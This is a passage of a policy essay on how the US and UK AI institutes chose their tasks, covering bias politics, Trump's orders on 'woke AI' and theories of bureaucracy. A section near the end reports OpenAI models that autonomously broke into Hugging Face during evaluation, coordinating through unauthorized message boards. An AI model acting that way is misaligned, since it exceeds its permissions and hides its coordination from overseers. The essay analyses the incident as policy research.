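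The House Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government turned to AI in February 2024, with a report on grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF). Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the subcommittee, summarized the complaint in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*. She wrote that the foundation had given universities and nonprofits millions of dollars to design AI tools that could censor online speech "at scale", and had tried to hide its role. A second report, in December 2024, called AI "Censorship's Next Frontier". The subcommittee also put Biden's 2023 AI order into the record of one of its hearings, along with a bill by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, to ban federal grants for disinformation research.

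Biden's order was easy for Republicans to attack because it named disinformation as a harm in its first paragraph and listed "advancing equity and civil rights" among its principles. Biden had signed an order on racial equity on his first day in office, so by 2023 people already associated the word "equity" with his party's programs. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published in January 2023, used similar language, warning that AI systems can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes". A Republican who had spent two years investigating platform moderation would probably not have found that sentence as routine as a civil rights lawyer would.

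### Why Republicans call this work censorship

Republicans start from the fact that somebody has to decide what is false or unfair. The First Amendment stops officials from banning lawful speech, but a company can remove whatever it likes from its own service. An official who persuades a company to remove speech therefore gets the same result without a law or a trial. This pressure would be harder to see with AI, because someone whose post is deleted can complain, but nobody knows what a chatbot would have said if it had been trained differently.

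Republicans also argue that a narrow security remit does not stop an agency from moving into censorship. In a report on CISA, the Senate Commerce Committee noted that Congress had created the agency with wide bipartisan support to protect national security, and argued that it had then become an "unaccountable censorship agency". The committee warned Congress to remember this when considering new agencies for AI. By that reasoning, an AI institute that starts by testing for bioweapons risks could later judge political speech.

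Their best evidence comes from Google's Gemini. In February 2024 users found that it drew racially varied Vikings and Founding Fathers. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, apparently so that a request for a doctor would not always produce a white man, but had failed to exclude cases where variety was plainly wrong. The company apologized and paused the feature. A measure against bias had made a widely used product less accurate, and Google had not noticed before release.

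The argument is weaker on the role of government. Nobody has shown that federal officials asked Google for those images. In the platform case, the Supreme Court's majority noted that the companies had their own reasons to moderate and had often acted before officials contacted them. Gemini's failure is also a reason to do more bias testing, since a tester who had asked for pictures of popes and senators from several centuries would have caught it.

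Bias researchers also reject the label "ideological". Smith (2025), in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*, criticized the government for replacing work on discrimination in models' outputs with work on "ideological bias". Researchers can measure how unequal a model's results are without making a political judgment, but deciding how much inequality is acceptable, and whether a developer should change the results to correct it, requires one. Republicans have a stronger case when they object to officials settling those questions privately with companies than when they object to the measurement.

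### How "bias" changed its meaning

In January 2025 Trump signed an order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". As Smith noted, NIST echoed that language in the agreements that outside scientists sign to work with the US institute. WIRED reported the change in March 2025, in an article that EMEA Tribune republished as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners, and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also cut the tasks of tracing the origin of content and labeling AI-made material. One working group was to develop testing tools that would "expand America's global AI position".

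Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a nonprofit working with the institute, said the changes came more or less directly from the White House. She wasn't surprised that "rewriting the plan was necessary to continue to exist". Other partners were angrier, and one predicted that discriminatory algorithms would go unchecked. WIRED's reporter could not determine whether the new wording would change much of the research.

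In July 2025 the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" (DEI) from its risk framework. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation. Whoever drafted the instruction seems to have assumed that a Biden-era document on AI risk must contain the word. In August 2026 NIST still described the revision as in progress, so companies had spent more than a year using a framework that the government had partly rejected.

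Trump signed an order against "woke AI" on the day he released the plan. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports him saying that the American people do not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order covers only what the government buys. Agencies may buy a large language model only if its developer has followed two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can easily see them.

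The Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) gives three examples: a model that altered historical figures, one that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other groups, and one that told a user not to "misgender" another person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump called DEI an "existential threat to reliable AI", borrowing a phrase that AI safety researchers use for the risk of human extinction.

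The order's definition of DEI oddly includes both "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" and the concepts of "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Under a literal reading, a model that marks down women's job applications would break the rule, but a researcher who attributed the result to unconscious bias in the training data would be using a concept condemned in the same sentence.

Russell Vought, the White House budget director, turned the order into purchasing rules that December. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies to collect four things from every vendor: its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can also ask for the results of the vendor's bias tests, such as "testing prompt pairs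 for politically-oriented topics". A tester might ask for one speech in favor of a Democratic tax plan and another in favor of a Republican one, then compare how thorough they are.

Researchers who study discrimination send a model two résumés that are identical except for the name and compare the scores. Trump's officials kept almost the same method but changed which pairs they compare.

| | Usual meaning in 2023 | Meaning in federal policy since 2025 |
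|---|---|---|
| Bias | Unfair results for groups of people | Political judgments that developers build into a model |
| Typical test | The same application under two names | The same request about two parties or causes |
| Misinformation | False content that spreads among the public | Chinese party claims in Chinese models; errors that could mislead intelligence analysts |
| Who checks | NIST through guidance, other departments through civil rights law | Vendors test; purchasing agencies read the documents |

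The last meaning of misinformation comes from NIST's research consortium, which dropped "Safety Institute" from its name in May 2026. One of its six groups, run with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, has "Bias Effects" in its title. NIST says the group looks for ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning so that analysts can rely on language models. The consortium is also restarting its group on chemical and biological security.

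The purchasing rules are weaker than Trump's language suggests. Vought exempted national security systems, though he encouraged agencies to apply the rules to them. He told agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". He also exempted general testing standards, so the rules give the US center no role in checking models for political slant. The rules expire in December 2027 unless the budget director extends them. Agencies have begun to comply, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued contracting guidance in May 2026.

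Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, supports the rules' stated aim but doubts that they will achieve it. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objected that vendors evaluate themselves and receive the complaints about their own products. Hickok's main example is Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI. A coalition that included the center had told the budget office that Grok promoted claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated talking points of Holocaust deniers, but the administration kept expanding Grok's use. xAI had signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, before the rules existed, at 42 cents per agency.

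If officials had applied the "truth-seeking" rule evenly, Grok would have been an obvious first system to investigate. They may have done so privately, but the public record fits the critics' suspicion that the rule is aimed at one kind of slant.

### What happened to gun research

The history of American research on gun injuries shows that vague wording in a law can do more damage than a ban. In 1996 Congress barred the CDC from using its injury-prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". The provision, known as the Dickey Amendment after the Arkansas Republican Jay Dickey, followed a National Rifle Association campaign against CDC-funded studies, including one that linked guns in the home to a higher risk of homicide there.

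The text did not forbid research, but Congress also took $2.6 million from the budget of the CDC's injury center, the amount the agency had spent on firearm research the year before, and assigned it to brain injuries. CDC officials could not tell which findings a hostile legislator would call advocacy, and largely stopped funding firearm research. Congress later applied similar wording to the National Institutes of Health. In 2013, after the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama told the CDC to resume its research, but Congress did not provide the money he asked for.

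Recovery took more than two decades. In 2018 Congress clarified that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence, and in December 2019 it provided $25 million, shared between the two agencies. The amendment stayed in the law. Dickey had changed his mind long before, and had joined the former head of the CDC's injury center in arguing publicly for the research.

A bias researcher at NIST who finds that a model scores Black applicants lower can't be sure whether a superior will see the finding as evidence of discrimination or as an example of DEI. Trump's order condemns both, so the safe choice is to study something else. In April 2025 the NSF also began canceling grants on misinformation and on diversity.

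The comparison has limits. Congress wrote the Dickey wording into spending laws year after year, whereas a new president could quickly withdraw Trump's AI instructions. Universities and companies can also test a public chatbot for bias without federal help, although they usually can't test one before its release. Massie's bill would have been closer to the gun precedent, and it would have gone further than the Dickey wording by targeting research grants and not just advocacy, but it did not become law.

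### Voters are less divided than officials

Democrats have been more likely than Republicans to support government action against false information. In 2023, 70% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans told Pew that they supported restrictions. The gap had narrowed by 2025, mainly because support among Democrats fell.

The parties are much closer on AI itself. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 and found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults that spring, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. In another Pew survey from 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the government to regulate AI well, a gap that may only reflect who was president.

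Concern about AI bias is more widespread than the partisan dispute suggests. In August 2024, 55% of the 5,410 adults in a Pew survey were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI. Democrats and those who lean Democratic make up about half of the public, so some of that concern must come from Republicans. But the question didn't define bias, so a Democrat may have been thinking of a mortgage algorithm and a Republican of Gemini's images of non-white Vikings, and they would want different tests.

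### Harms that both parties care about

Republican objections to work on the present harms of AI do not extend to child safety. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had sponsored it in the Senate, and the House had passed it by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. That September the Federal Trade Commission, under a Republican chairman, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use their companion chatbots. A month later Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed banning such companions for minors.

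One federal law requires content moderation, and most Republicans evidently accept moderation when there is an identifiable victim and no political opinion is at stake. Concern about job loss from AI isn't limited to Democrats either. In his action plan, Trump told the Labor Department to set up a research hub that would repeatedly analyze AI's effects on workers and develop scenarios for different levels of impact.

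So the partisan dispute is about two narrower ideas, that officials may judge political claims and that they may measure fairness between racial or sexual groups. It also seems to be more about particular tasks than about the agencies that do them. In 2026 Trump's Justice Department agreed to restrict CISA's contacts with platforms, and about two months later Trump gave CISA a share of the government's classified hacking tests.

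### Attempts to make catastrophic risk partisan

Work on catastrophic risk nearly became a partisan subject too. For a few months, Trump's officials hardly distinguished between AI safety and AI fairness. In February 2025, Vice President Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that, within days, the administration was targeting the US institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because it was so new. NIST then revised its agreements to remove both "AI safety" and "AI fairness".

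In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to win regulations that would suit it. Sacks also lobbied against the testing order in 2026, weeks after the administration had removed Collin Burns from the US center over his ties to Anthropic.

Testing AI models for security risks has drawn support from both parties. Trump's action plan told the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for biological, chemical and hacking risks. It also called for a military research program on interpretability (explaining why a model acts as it does) and control (keeping it within limits). The White House justified that program by saying that unpredictable AI is hard to use in defense, so security language helped at least in this case. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat,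 proposed compulsory federal evaluations of advanced AI, including tests for loss of control. The following month Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to Biden, both signed a public call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

Whether the government should impose requirements on AI developers is still a partisan question, although Hawley shows that Republicans differ on it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which announced the voluntary tests of June 2026, stressed that nothing in the order created a licensing requirement. It contrasted the order with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" and listed the order on ideological bias among Trump's earlier achievements. The White House evidently saw no conflict between testing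 models for hacking skills and rejecting the old kind of bias work.

A subject's association with one party can't explain everything that Commerce left off the center's task list in 2025. The list omits privacy and child safety, although Republicans had not campaigned against privacy research and actively supported work on child safety. Other federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, handled child safety, and Commerce may not have thought of it as a job for a standards agency.

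## What do theories of bureaucracy say about how an agency picks its tasks?

Party politics helps explain why American officials turned against bias testing in 2025, but not why the UK institute had published almost nothing on bias before then, although its own ministers had asked for that work. Political scientists and economists have long studied such gaps between an agency's instructions and its output. They disagree about whether the cause is agency heads avoiding trouble, staff doing what earns rewards, politicians exerting control, or sudden events.

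Elections best explain why the British and American institutes' mandates changed, while the work done within those mandates is best explained by staff. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 is the best test so far of how an event can affect the institutes. It probably helped the UK institute get more money, but it didn't change either institute's formal tasks.

### Why agency heads turn work down

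The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy: What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* (1989) that, contrary to a common assumption, government agencies do not always want more tasks. One of his examples was the Massachusetts registry that issues driving licenses. It could have offered to collect taxes at the same counters, but Wilson found little sign that it had tried to expand.

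Wilson thought agency heads mostly want autonomy, meaning a job that is clearly theirs and few people who can interfere with it. According to a reader's review on Goodreads, J. Edgar Hoover kept the FBI out of drug enforcement because he feared the work would corrupt or distract his agents. Wilson advised agency heads to look for tasks that nobody else performs, be careful with joint projects, and avoid work that would bring them hostile or divided constituencies.

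Bias testing looks unattractive by these standards. Civil rights groups and many Republicans want opposite things from it, and universities and regulators already study bias. By contrast, few outsiders can run a test that needs classified knowledge of biological weapons. Wilson would probably have expected the head of an AI institute to neglect bias even under ministers sympathetic to the work, as happened in Britain.

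Wilson's theory explains the institutes' later tasks less well. During 2025 the UK institute took on crime, emotional dependence and the labor market, working with the Home Office on crime. None of these subjects has organized opponents, so the expansion doesn't contradict Wilson outright, but it isn't what he would have advised. The US center's new job of lobbying against foreign regulation fits the theory even less well, because it is far from the work of a testing laboratory. The center had no permanent director to resist the assignment in June 2025, because Elizabeth Kelly had left in February.

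Wilson also considered what outsiders can observe, noting that police chiefs rarely lose their jobs because crime has risen but can easily lose them if an officer beats a prisoner. Similarly, although anyone can count the US center's 40 evaluations, nobody can tell how many attacks they prevented. An AI institute's managers therefore have more to fear from one visible mistake, such as leaking a company's model or accusing a developer of racism on disputed evidence, than from missing a slow harm for years.

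Wilson didn't think this was a general law, because he considered agencies too varied for a single theory, a point the blogger davekasten stresses in a review of the book. According to The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012), Wilson also distinguished executives, who guard the agency's turf, from front-line "operators", who define its culture through their daily work. In an AI institute the operators are researchers, who may have different goals from their directors.

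Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, puts more weight on reputation, meaning what an agency's audiences believe it can do that others can't. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he studied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where medical officer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The agency's standing rose, and in 1962 Congress gave it stronger powers over new drugs.

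On Carpenter's account, an institute will choose work that shows a rare skill to the audiences it depends on. Testing unreleased models for weapons risks should impress ministers, intelligence agencies and AI companies, while auditing hiring bias would mainly impress groups with little say over the institute's future. The UK institute has evidently earned some standing with ministers, since Andy Burnham read parts of its letter on loss of control to senior MPs. The US center had a weaker claim to such standing. President Trump chose the NSA to decide which models were dangerously good at hacking, a field where the NSA's reputation is decades older than the center's.

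Reputation can also weaken politicians' control. According to *Reputation-Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power* (2021), overseers of a well-regarded agency must compete with its authority and with the audiences that defend it. Neither AI institute seems close to having that kind of protection. Research groups protested when Peter Kyle dropped bias from the British mandate, but nobody depended on the institute's bias tests, because it had published none.

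### When rewarding one task starves another

Economists can explain why an agency neglects some tasks without assuming that anyone fears making enemies. In a standard "principal-agent" problem, an employer (the principal) relies on a worker (the agent) whose effort is hard to observe. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked what happens when the worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

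Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not capture. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that this could happen even if teachers respond to incentives exactly as intended. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same person's attention.

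A small version of their model shows the mechanism. Suppose that an institute's staff divide their effort between hacking tests (task 1) and research on emotional dependence (task 2). They put in efforts *t*1 and *t*2, and each unit of effort brings a reward of *b*1 or *b*2. The rewards could be ministers' praise, a bigger budget, publications or better jobs later. Effort also has a cost:

cost = ½(*t*1² + *t*2²) + *g*·*t*1·*t*2.

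The number *g* measures how much the tasks compete. If the same few engineers do both, or if a company opens its model to testers for only a few weeks, *g* is positive, and more work on one task makes work on the other harder. If a shared tool helps with both, *g* is negative.

Staff keep adding effort to a task until a little more would cost as much as it earns. That condition gives *b*1 = *t*1 + *g*·*t*2 for hacking tests and *b*2 = *t*2 + *g*·*t*1 for research on dependence. Solving the two equations together gives

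*t*1 = (*b*1 − *g*·*b*2) / (1 − *g*²) and *t*2 = (*b*2 − *g*·*b*1) / (1 − *g*²).

| Competition between tasks (*g*) | Reward for hacking tests | Reward for dependence research | Effort on hacking tests | Effort on dependence research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

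The numbers are only illustrative. With *g* at 0.5 and equal rewards, each task gets 0.67 units of effort. Suppose a minister likes hacking scores and raises the reward for them to 1.5. Effort on hacking doubles to 1.33, while effort on emotional dependence halves to 0.33, although its reward hasn't changed. At a reward of 2 for hacking, research on dependence stops, though the minister didn't order this and may not notice.

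If the tasks don't compete, the extra reward doesn't reduce research on dependence, and if they help each other, both grow. So the prediction depends on the sign of *g*, which outsiders can't observe directly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also suggests why the rewards might be unequal to begin with. When tasks don't compete, the best reward for a task is

*b* = *B* / (1 + *r*·*c*·σ²),

where *B* is the value of extra effort to the employer, *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, *c* is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the amount of random error in the measurement. If *B* is 3 for both tasks and *r* and *c* are both 1, an error of 1 gives a reward of 1.5 and an error of 2 gives a reward of 1. Two equally valuable tasks then earn different rewards only because one is harder to measure. An employer who set those rewards and forgot that the tasks compete would get the lopsided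 result in the table's second row.

If nobody can measure the second task, a careful employer would reward the first task less, because that is the only way to encourage the second through rewards. Suppose the tasks are equally valuable, *g* is 0.5 and the employer can measure the first perfectly. The best reward for the first task is then half its value. If the second task is twice as valuable as the first, the best reward for the first is zero. This assumes that staff would do some of the second task without a reward, as many researchers would.

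Hacking tests are a good example of a measurable task. When the US center asked models to build attacks from 41 known browser flaws, it could report the share of milestones each model reached and rank the models. Emotional dependence is harder to measure because it may develop over months, many other things in a user's life affect it, and there is no agreed level at which it becomes harmful. A minister who wants evidence of progress by the next budget will find it more easily in the hacking results.

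Civil servants, however, earn mostly fixed salaries, which Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend for jobs with an important task that nobody can measure. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) explains why the problem can persist anyway. Congress rewards and punishes whole agencies through budgets, hearings and changes in their powers, and a president can remove their political appointees. These tools are cruder than a commission on sales, but they push agencies toward results that politicians can see. The Forest Service, Biber's main case, has to balance timber production against wildlife, and some observers accuse it of favoring timber. One difficulty is that rare animals are hard to find and count.

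Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, concluded that agencies will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with measurable ones, even if staff share the politicians' aims and no industry has captured the agency. By his theory, an AI institute could neglect societal harms even if no one in it is hostile to the subject.

One of Biber's remedies is to split conflicting goals between agencies. Kyle did something similar when he pointed to other government programs for work on bias. But Biber warned that connected goals are often difficult to separate, and those programs did not get the institute's access to unreleased models. Biber also described giving a second agency a say in the first one's decisions. For example, an equality regulator could comment on the institute's testing plans, which would be easy to arrange, but the comments would not be binding. A stronger version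 would let the regulator block decisions, as the US wildlife agency can when a project threatens an endangered species.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommended that an organization put tasks that can be measured in separate jobs from those that can't. The UK institute roughly follows that design by having separate teams for societal resilience and cyberattacks. The teams still share a budget and directors, so they may compete for funding and the directors' attention instead.

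#### Where measurement fails as an explanation

Two facts suggest that the institutes don't choose problems mainly by how easy they are to measure. Bias is one of the easier harms to score, for example with paired résumés. People disagree about how large a gap is acceptable, but many security tests have the same problem. Loss of control is much harder to measure, yet it received the largest sum in the UK institute's published list of grants.

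The theory explains how staff study a subject better than it explains why they chose it. For example, the UK institute's first tests of criminal misuse measured how often a model complied with requests, but not how good its help was. The quality of the help is harder to score but matters more to fraud victims.

A different kind of conflict may trouble the US center more, since its mandate requires it both to test American companies' models and to defend those companies against foreign rules. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), a study of a broad set of US federal agencies, found that those with more programs performed worse. Much of this effect seemed to come from agencies that had to support and restrain the same target, where staff were less certain how their work connected to the agency's goals. According to the study, setting priorities or separating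 the missions internally doesn't always help, since either can lead to neglected goals or poor coordination. By this reasoning, adding bias tests to a security laboratory would do less damage than asking it to promote the companies it tests.

### Elections changed the mandates

The theories so far treat politicians as people who set rewards from a distance. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) gives them a more active role and distinguishes two ways of controlling an agency. Through oversight, politicians monitor officials and reward or punish them afterward. Through procedure, legislators decide in advance whom an agency must consult, what it must publish and who has to prove what.

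If lawmakers require an agency to hear from a particular group before every decision, that group can keep its influence after its allies lose an election. Political scientists call this "stacking the deck." *The Political Economy of Law* (2005), a later essay by the same three authors, treats such procedures as a way to influence courts and future elected officials as well as agencies.

The British and American founders did little to protect their institutes' original tasks from later politicians. They set up the institutes by ministerial decision and departmental announcement, so no statute obliged either one to test for bias or to consult anyone before dropping those tests. On McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's account, new politicians would therefore change the mandates quickly and easily. This happened in the US, where Trump took office in January 2025 and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick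 issued the narrower task list in June.

The British case fits less neatly with theories of political control, which usually assume that an agency answers to its own country's voters. Labour took over from the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the broad mandate for seven months. Kyle withdrew the bias work in February 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration, so the American election was probably the one that mattered. Still, Kyle and Lutnick gave the orders, and neither institute's staff seem to have asked for a new mandate. No obvious event in early 2025 made one necessary either.

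Organized groups can also influence what politicians want. *The Political Economy of Law*, by three authors writing jointly as McNollgast, describes "mobilization bias," the tendency of politics to over-represent some people's preferences. A group does better if it is small, already organized for another purpose and largely agreed on what it wants. The handful of companies that build frontier models easily meet the first two conditions. People rejected by a biased hiring tool don't know one another, and many don't know a model was involved.

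This helps to explain why few people fought for the bias work, but it doesn't explain what the companies want. OpenAI has asked for more money for the US center, even though the center tests OpenAI's models. Companies may value official security tests because they get expert help with weapons risks, whereas a public finding of discrimination could expose them to lawsuits. No company seems to have said so openly, so this motive is a guess.

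Procedural controls on agencies have also failed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined how officials responded to public consultation when Medicare (US public health insurance, mainly for older people) changed the way it pays doctors. Officials were more responsive to physicians who expected lower fees than to the people the reform was supposed to benefit. If a law required public comment on an AI institute's test plans, developers might likewise have more influence than the people harmed by biased models.

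American presidents also have an advantage over Congress. The dissertation *Political Control, Bureaucratic Responsiveness, and Agency Structure* used federal executives' perceptions to find that agencies with several missions put presidential demands first. The dispute over the US center's reports fits that pattern. After Senator Ted Budd's request, the center published model evaluations only of Chinese models, which the White House apparently permitted.

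### Staff shaped much of the work

Political control explains the institutes' mandates better than it explains what they publish. If the UK institute had simply followed its ministers before February 2025, it would have published more on bias and misinformation alongside its security tests.

Wilson argued that when an agency's goals are vague, the professional training and earlier jobs of its staff do much to determine what they think the work is. "The full range of risks" is a vague goal. Few people in 2023 knew how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of those who did worked at AI companies or in AI safety research, a field that developed around loss of control and other catastrophic risks. At the UK institute, chief scientist Geoffrey Irving had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung had come from OpenAI's governance team. Paul Christiano, the US institute's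 first head of AI safety, had led alignment research at OpenAI. People with these backgrounds would probably start with self-replication and weapons even if a minister had listed bias as well.

Chris Summerfield, the neuroscientist in charge of societal impacts, is useful evidence because he was an exception. Large studies of persuasion and political information followed his hiring and came out in late 2025, months after Kyle had emphasized security. Hiring a specialist explains this work better than ease of measurement or the political climate, since persuasion was no easier to measure in 2025 than in 2023 and the climate had become less friendly to research on misinformation. The delay is unsurprising because experiments on thousands of people take longer than running a benchmark.

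Staff motives also help explain why an institute would work on loss of control without clear scores to measure that work. In the multitask model, a researcher's own interest in a task works like an added reward. The model therefore predicts that people who joined an institute because they feared losing control of AI will keep working on the problem, and that this work will suffer when they leave. The American evidence is consistent with this but can't prove it, because the center lost leaders and received a new task list in the same year.

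Hacking benchmarks existed before the institutes did, so a supporter of the measurement theory could reply, with some justification, that Irving's and Leung's fields were simply ahead in building tests. But by 2023 academics had been testing software for racial and sex bias for years, and an institute that wanted ready-made methods could have borrowed theirs.

#### Ties to the companies

Recruiting from AI laboratories also creates ties that politicians can use against an institute. Collin Burns lost the leadership of the US center in April 2026 because of his earlier work at Anthropic. British MPs have worried instead that a company may gain influence over a public body. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected to Matt Clifford's new lobbying job at Anthropic.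 Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, wanted to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would protect commercial information. ARIA is separate from the AI Security Institute, but both need people from the same small field.

The institutes' dependence on companies for access influences their choice of tasks more directly. Companies grant access voluntarily, so the institutes' directors have a reason to avoid tests that would make a developer refuse next time. Wilson's warning about hostile constituencies applies here too, but this constituency controls the models the institutes need to test.

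Access probably influences the timing and tone of reports more than the choice between societal harms and security. A bias test needs less cooperation from developers than a weapons test, because anyone can question a public chatbot, as Singapore's volunteers did. An institute that wanted to avoid offending developers might still leave the results unpublished, but lack of access can't explain a failure to run such tests. The need for access does explain why officials value security work with companies so highly, since that work would stop if access ended.

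### What the Hugging Face break-in changed

Events may also explain how an agency picks its tasks. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that governments act when a problem that people have noticed, a workable proposal and a favorable political mood come together. He called this brief opportunity a "policy window." A disaster can serve as what Kingdon called a "focusing event" by drawing attention to the problem, but someone still needs to have a proposal ready and the standing to push it. Later scholars, notably Thomas Birkland, refined the definition of focusing events to those that are sudden, uncommon and harmful (or clearly capable of harm), and that the public learns of at about the same time as officials do.

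In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once, so specialists run most policies quietly for years. Then a subject's public image changes, new institutions claim authority over it, and policy changes abruptly. American nuclear power followed this pattern as its image shifted from cheap energy to danger. Utilities had all but stopped ordering new reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which is often credited with the change.

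Baumgartner and Jones would expect an AI institute to go through long periods of little change and occasional large shifts, often with a move to a new part of government. The US and British institutes roughly fit this pattern. Hacking tests went to the NSA in the US, and the British institute moved to the Cabinet Office. The theory is less useful for predicting when a shift will come or which risks will get more attention.

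The incident at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, is a good test because it had all the features of a focusing event. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke into the platform while OpenAI was evaluating them. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent and found it "mind-blowing" that the models had acted autonomously.

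In August, OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and revealed that unauthorized message boards had been central to it (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*). METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used such a board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

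The incident was a cyberattack without a human attacker, so specialists in security and specialists in loss of control could both say it belonged to their field. An institute with either subject in its mandate had a reason to ask for more.

#### Mandates and budgets afterward

In Britain, Onwurah wrote to the AI minister on September 4 to ask how the government had assessed the incident, what reporting rules applied and whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough. The Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million in October. But in November Burnham was still offering companies help with evaluation and asking them to be open, and the institute had gained no power to compel them. The incident did not add a new subject to the institute's work, because loss of control had been part of its mandate since 2023.

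The US center changed less. Its budget was still $10 million a year in November, and its task list had gained the words "super intelligence" but almost nothing else. Its clearest response was to publish practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate AI. Trump had given the NSA its role on June 2, before the break-in, so the break-in can't have caused that shift, much as Three Mile Island can't have caused the fall in reactor orders.

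The strongest American reaction came from outside the federal government. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A lawsuit can punish a company after an attack, but it doesn't give either institute more staff.

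Even the British funding is uncertain evidence. Press coverage connected it to the year's security incidents, but the same package gave more to biosecurity than to the institute, which a break-in by software agents doesn't explain. Burnham had also become prime minister in the month of the break-in and wanted a new AI strategy. The government might have raised the institute's budget without the break-in, though perhaps by less.

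Both governments learned of the break-in at the same time, but only the UK is known to have given its institute more money, so the break-in can't have been enough on its own to produce an increase. Kingdon's theory explains the difference fairly well. The UK institute had an established program on loss of control and directors with access to a receptive prime minister. The US center, which lost its director in July, was badly placed to use the policy window, and an administration committed to voluntary testing had little wish to extend it.

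Societal harms can also produce focusing events, with unpredictable results. The failure of Google's image generator in February 2024 could have led to demand for better bias testing. Instead, Trump used it as an example in his order against "woke AI" 17 months later, after an election had put his party in charge of the response. Since a response can take that long, the few months since the Hugging Face event in July 2026 are too short to rule out a larger effect. New legal duties for developers in Britain would be better evidence of a larger effect than the changes so far, as would a bigger budget and explicit work on loss of control at the US center.

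## Does a national-security framing protect work on catastrophic risk?

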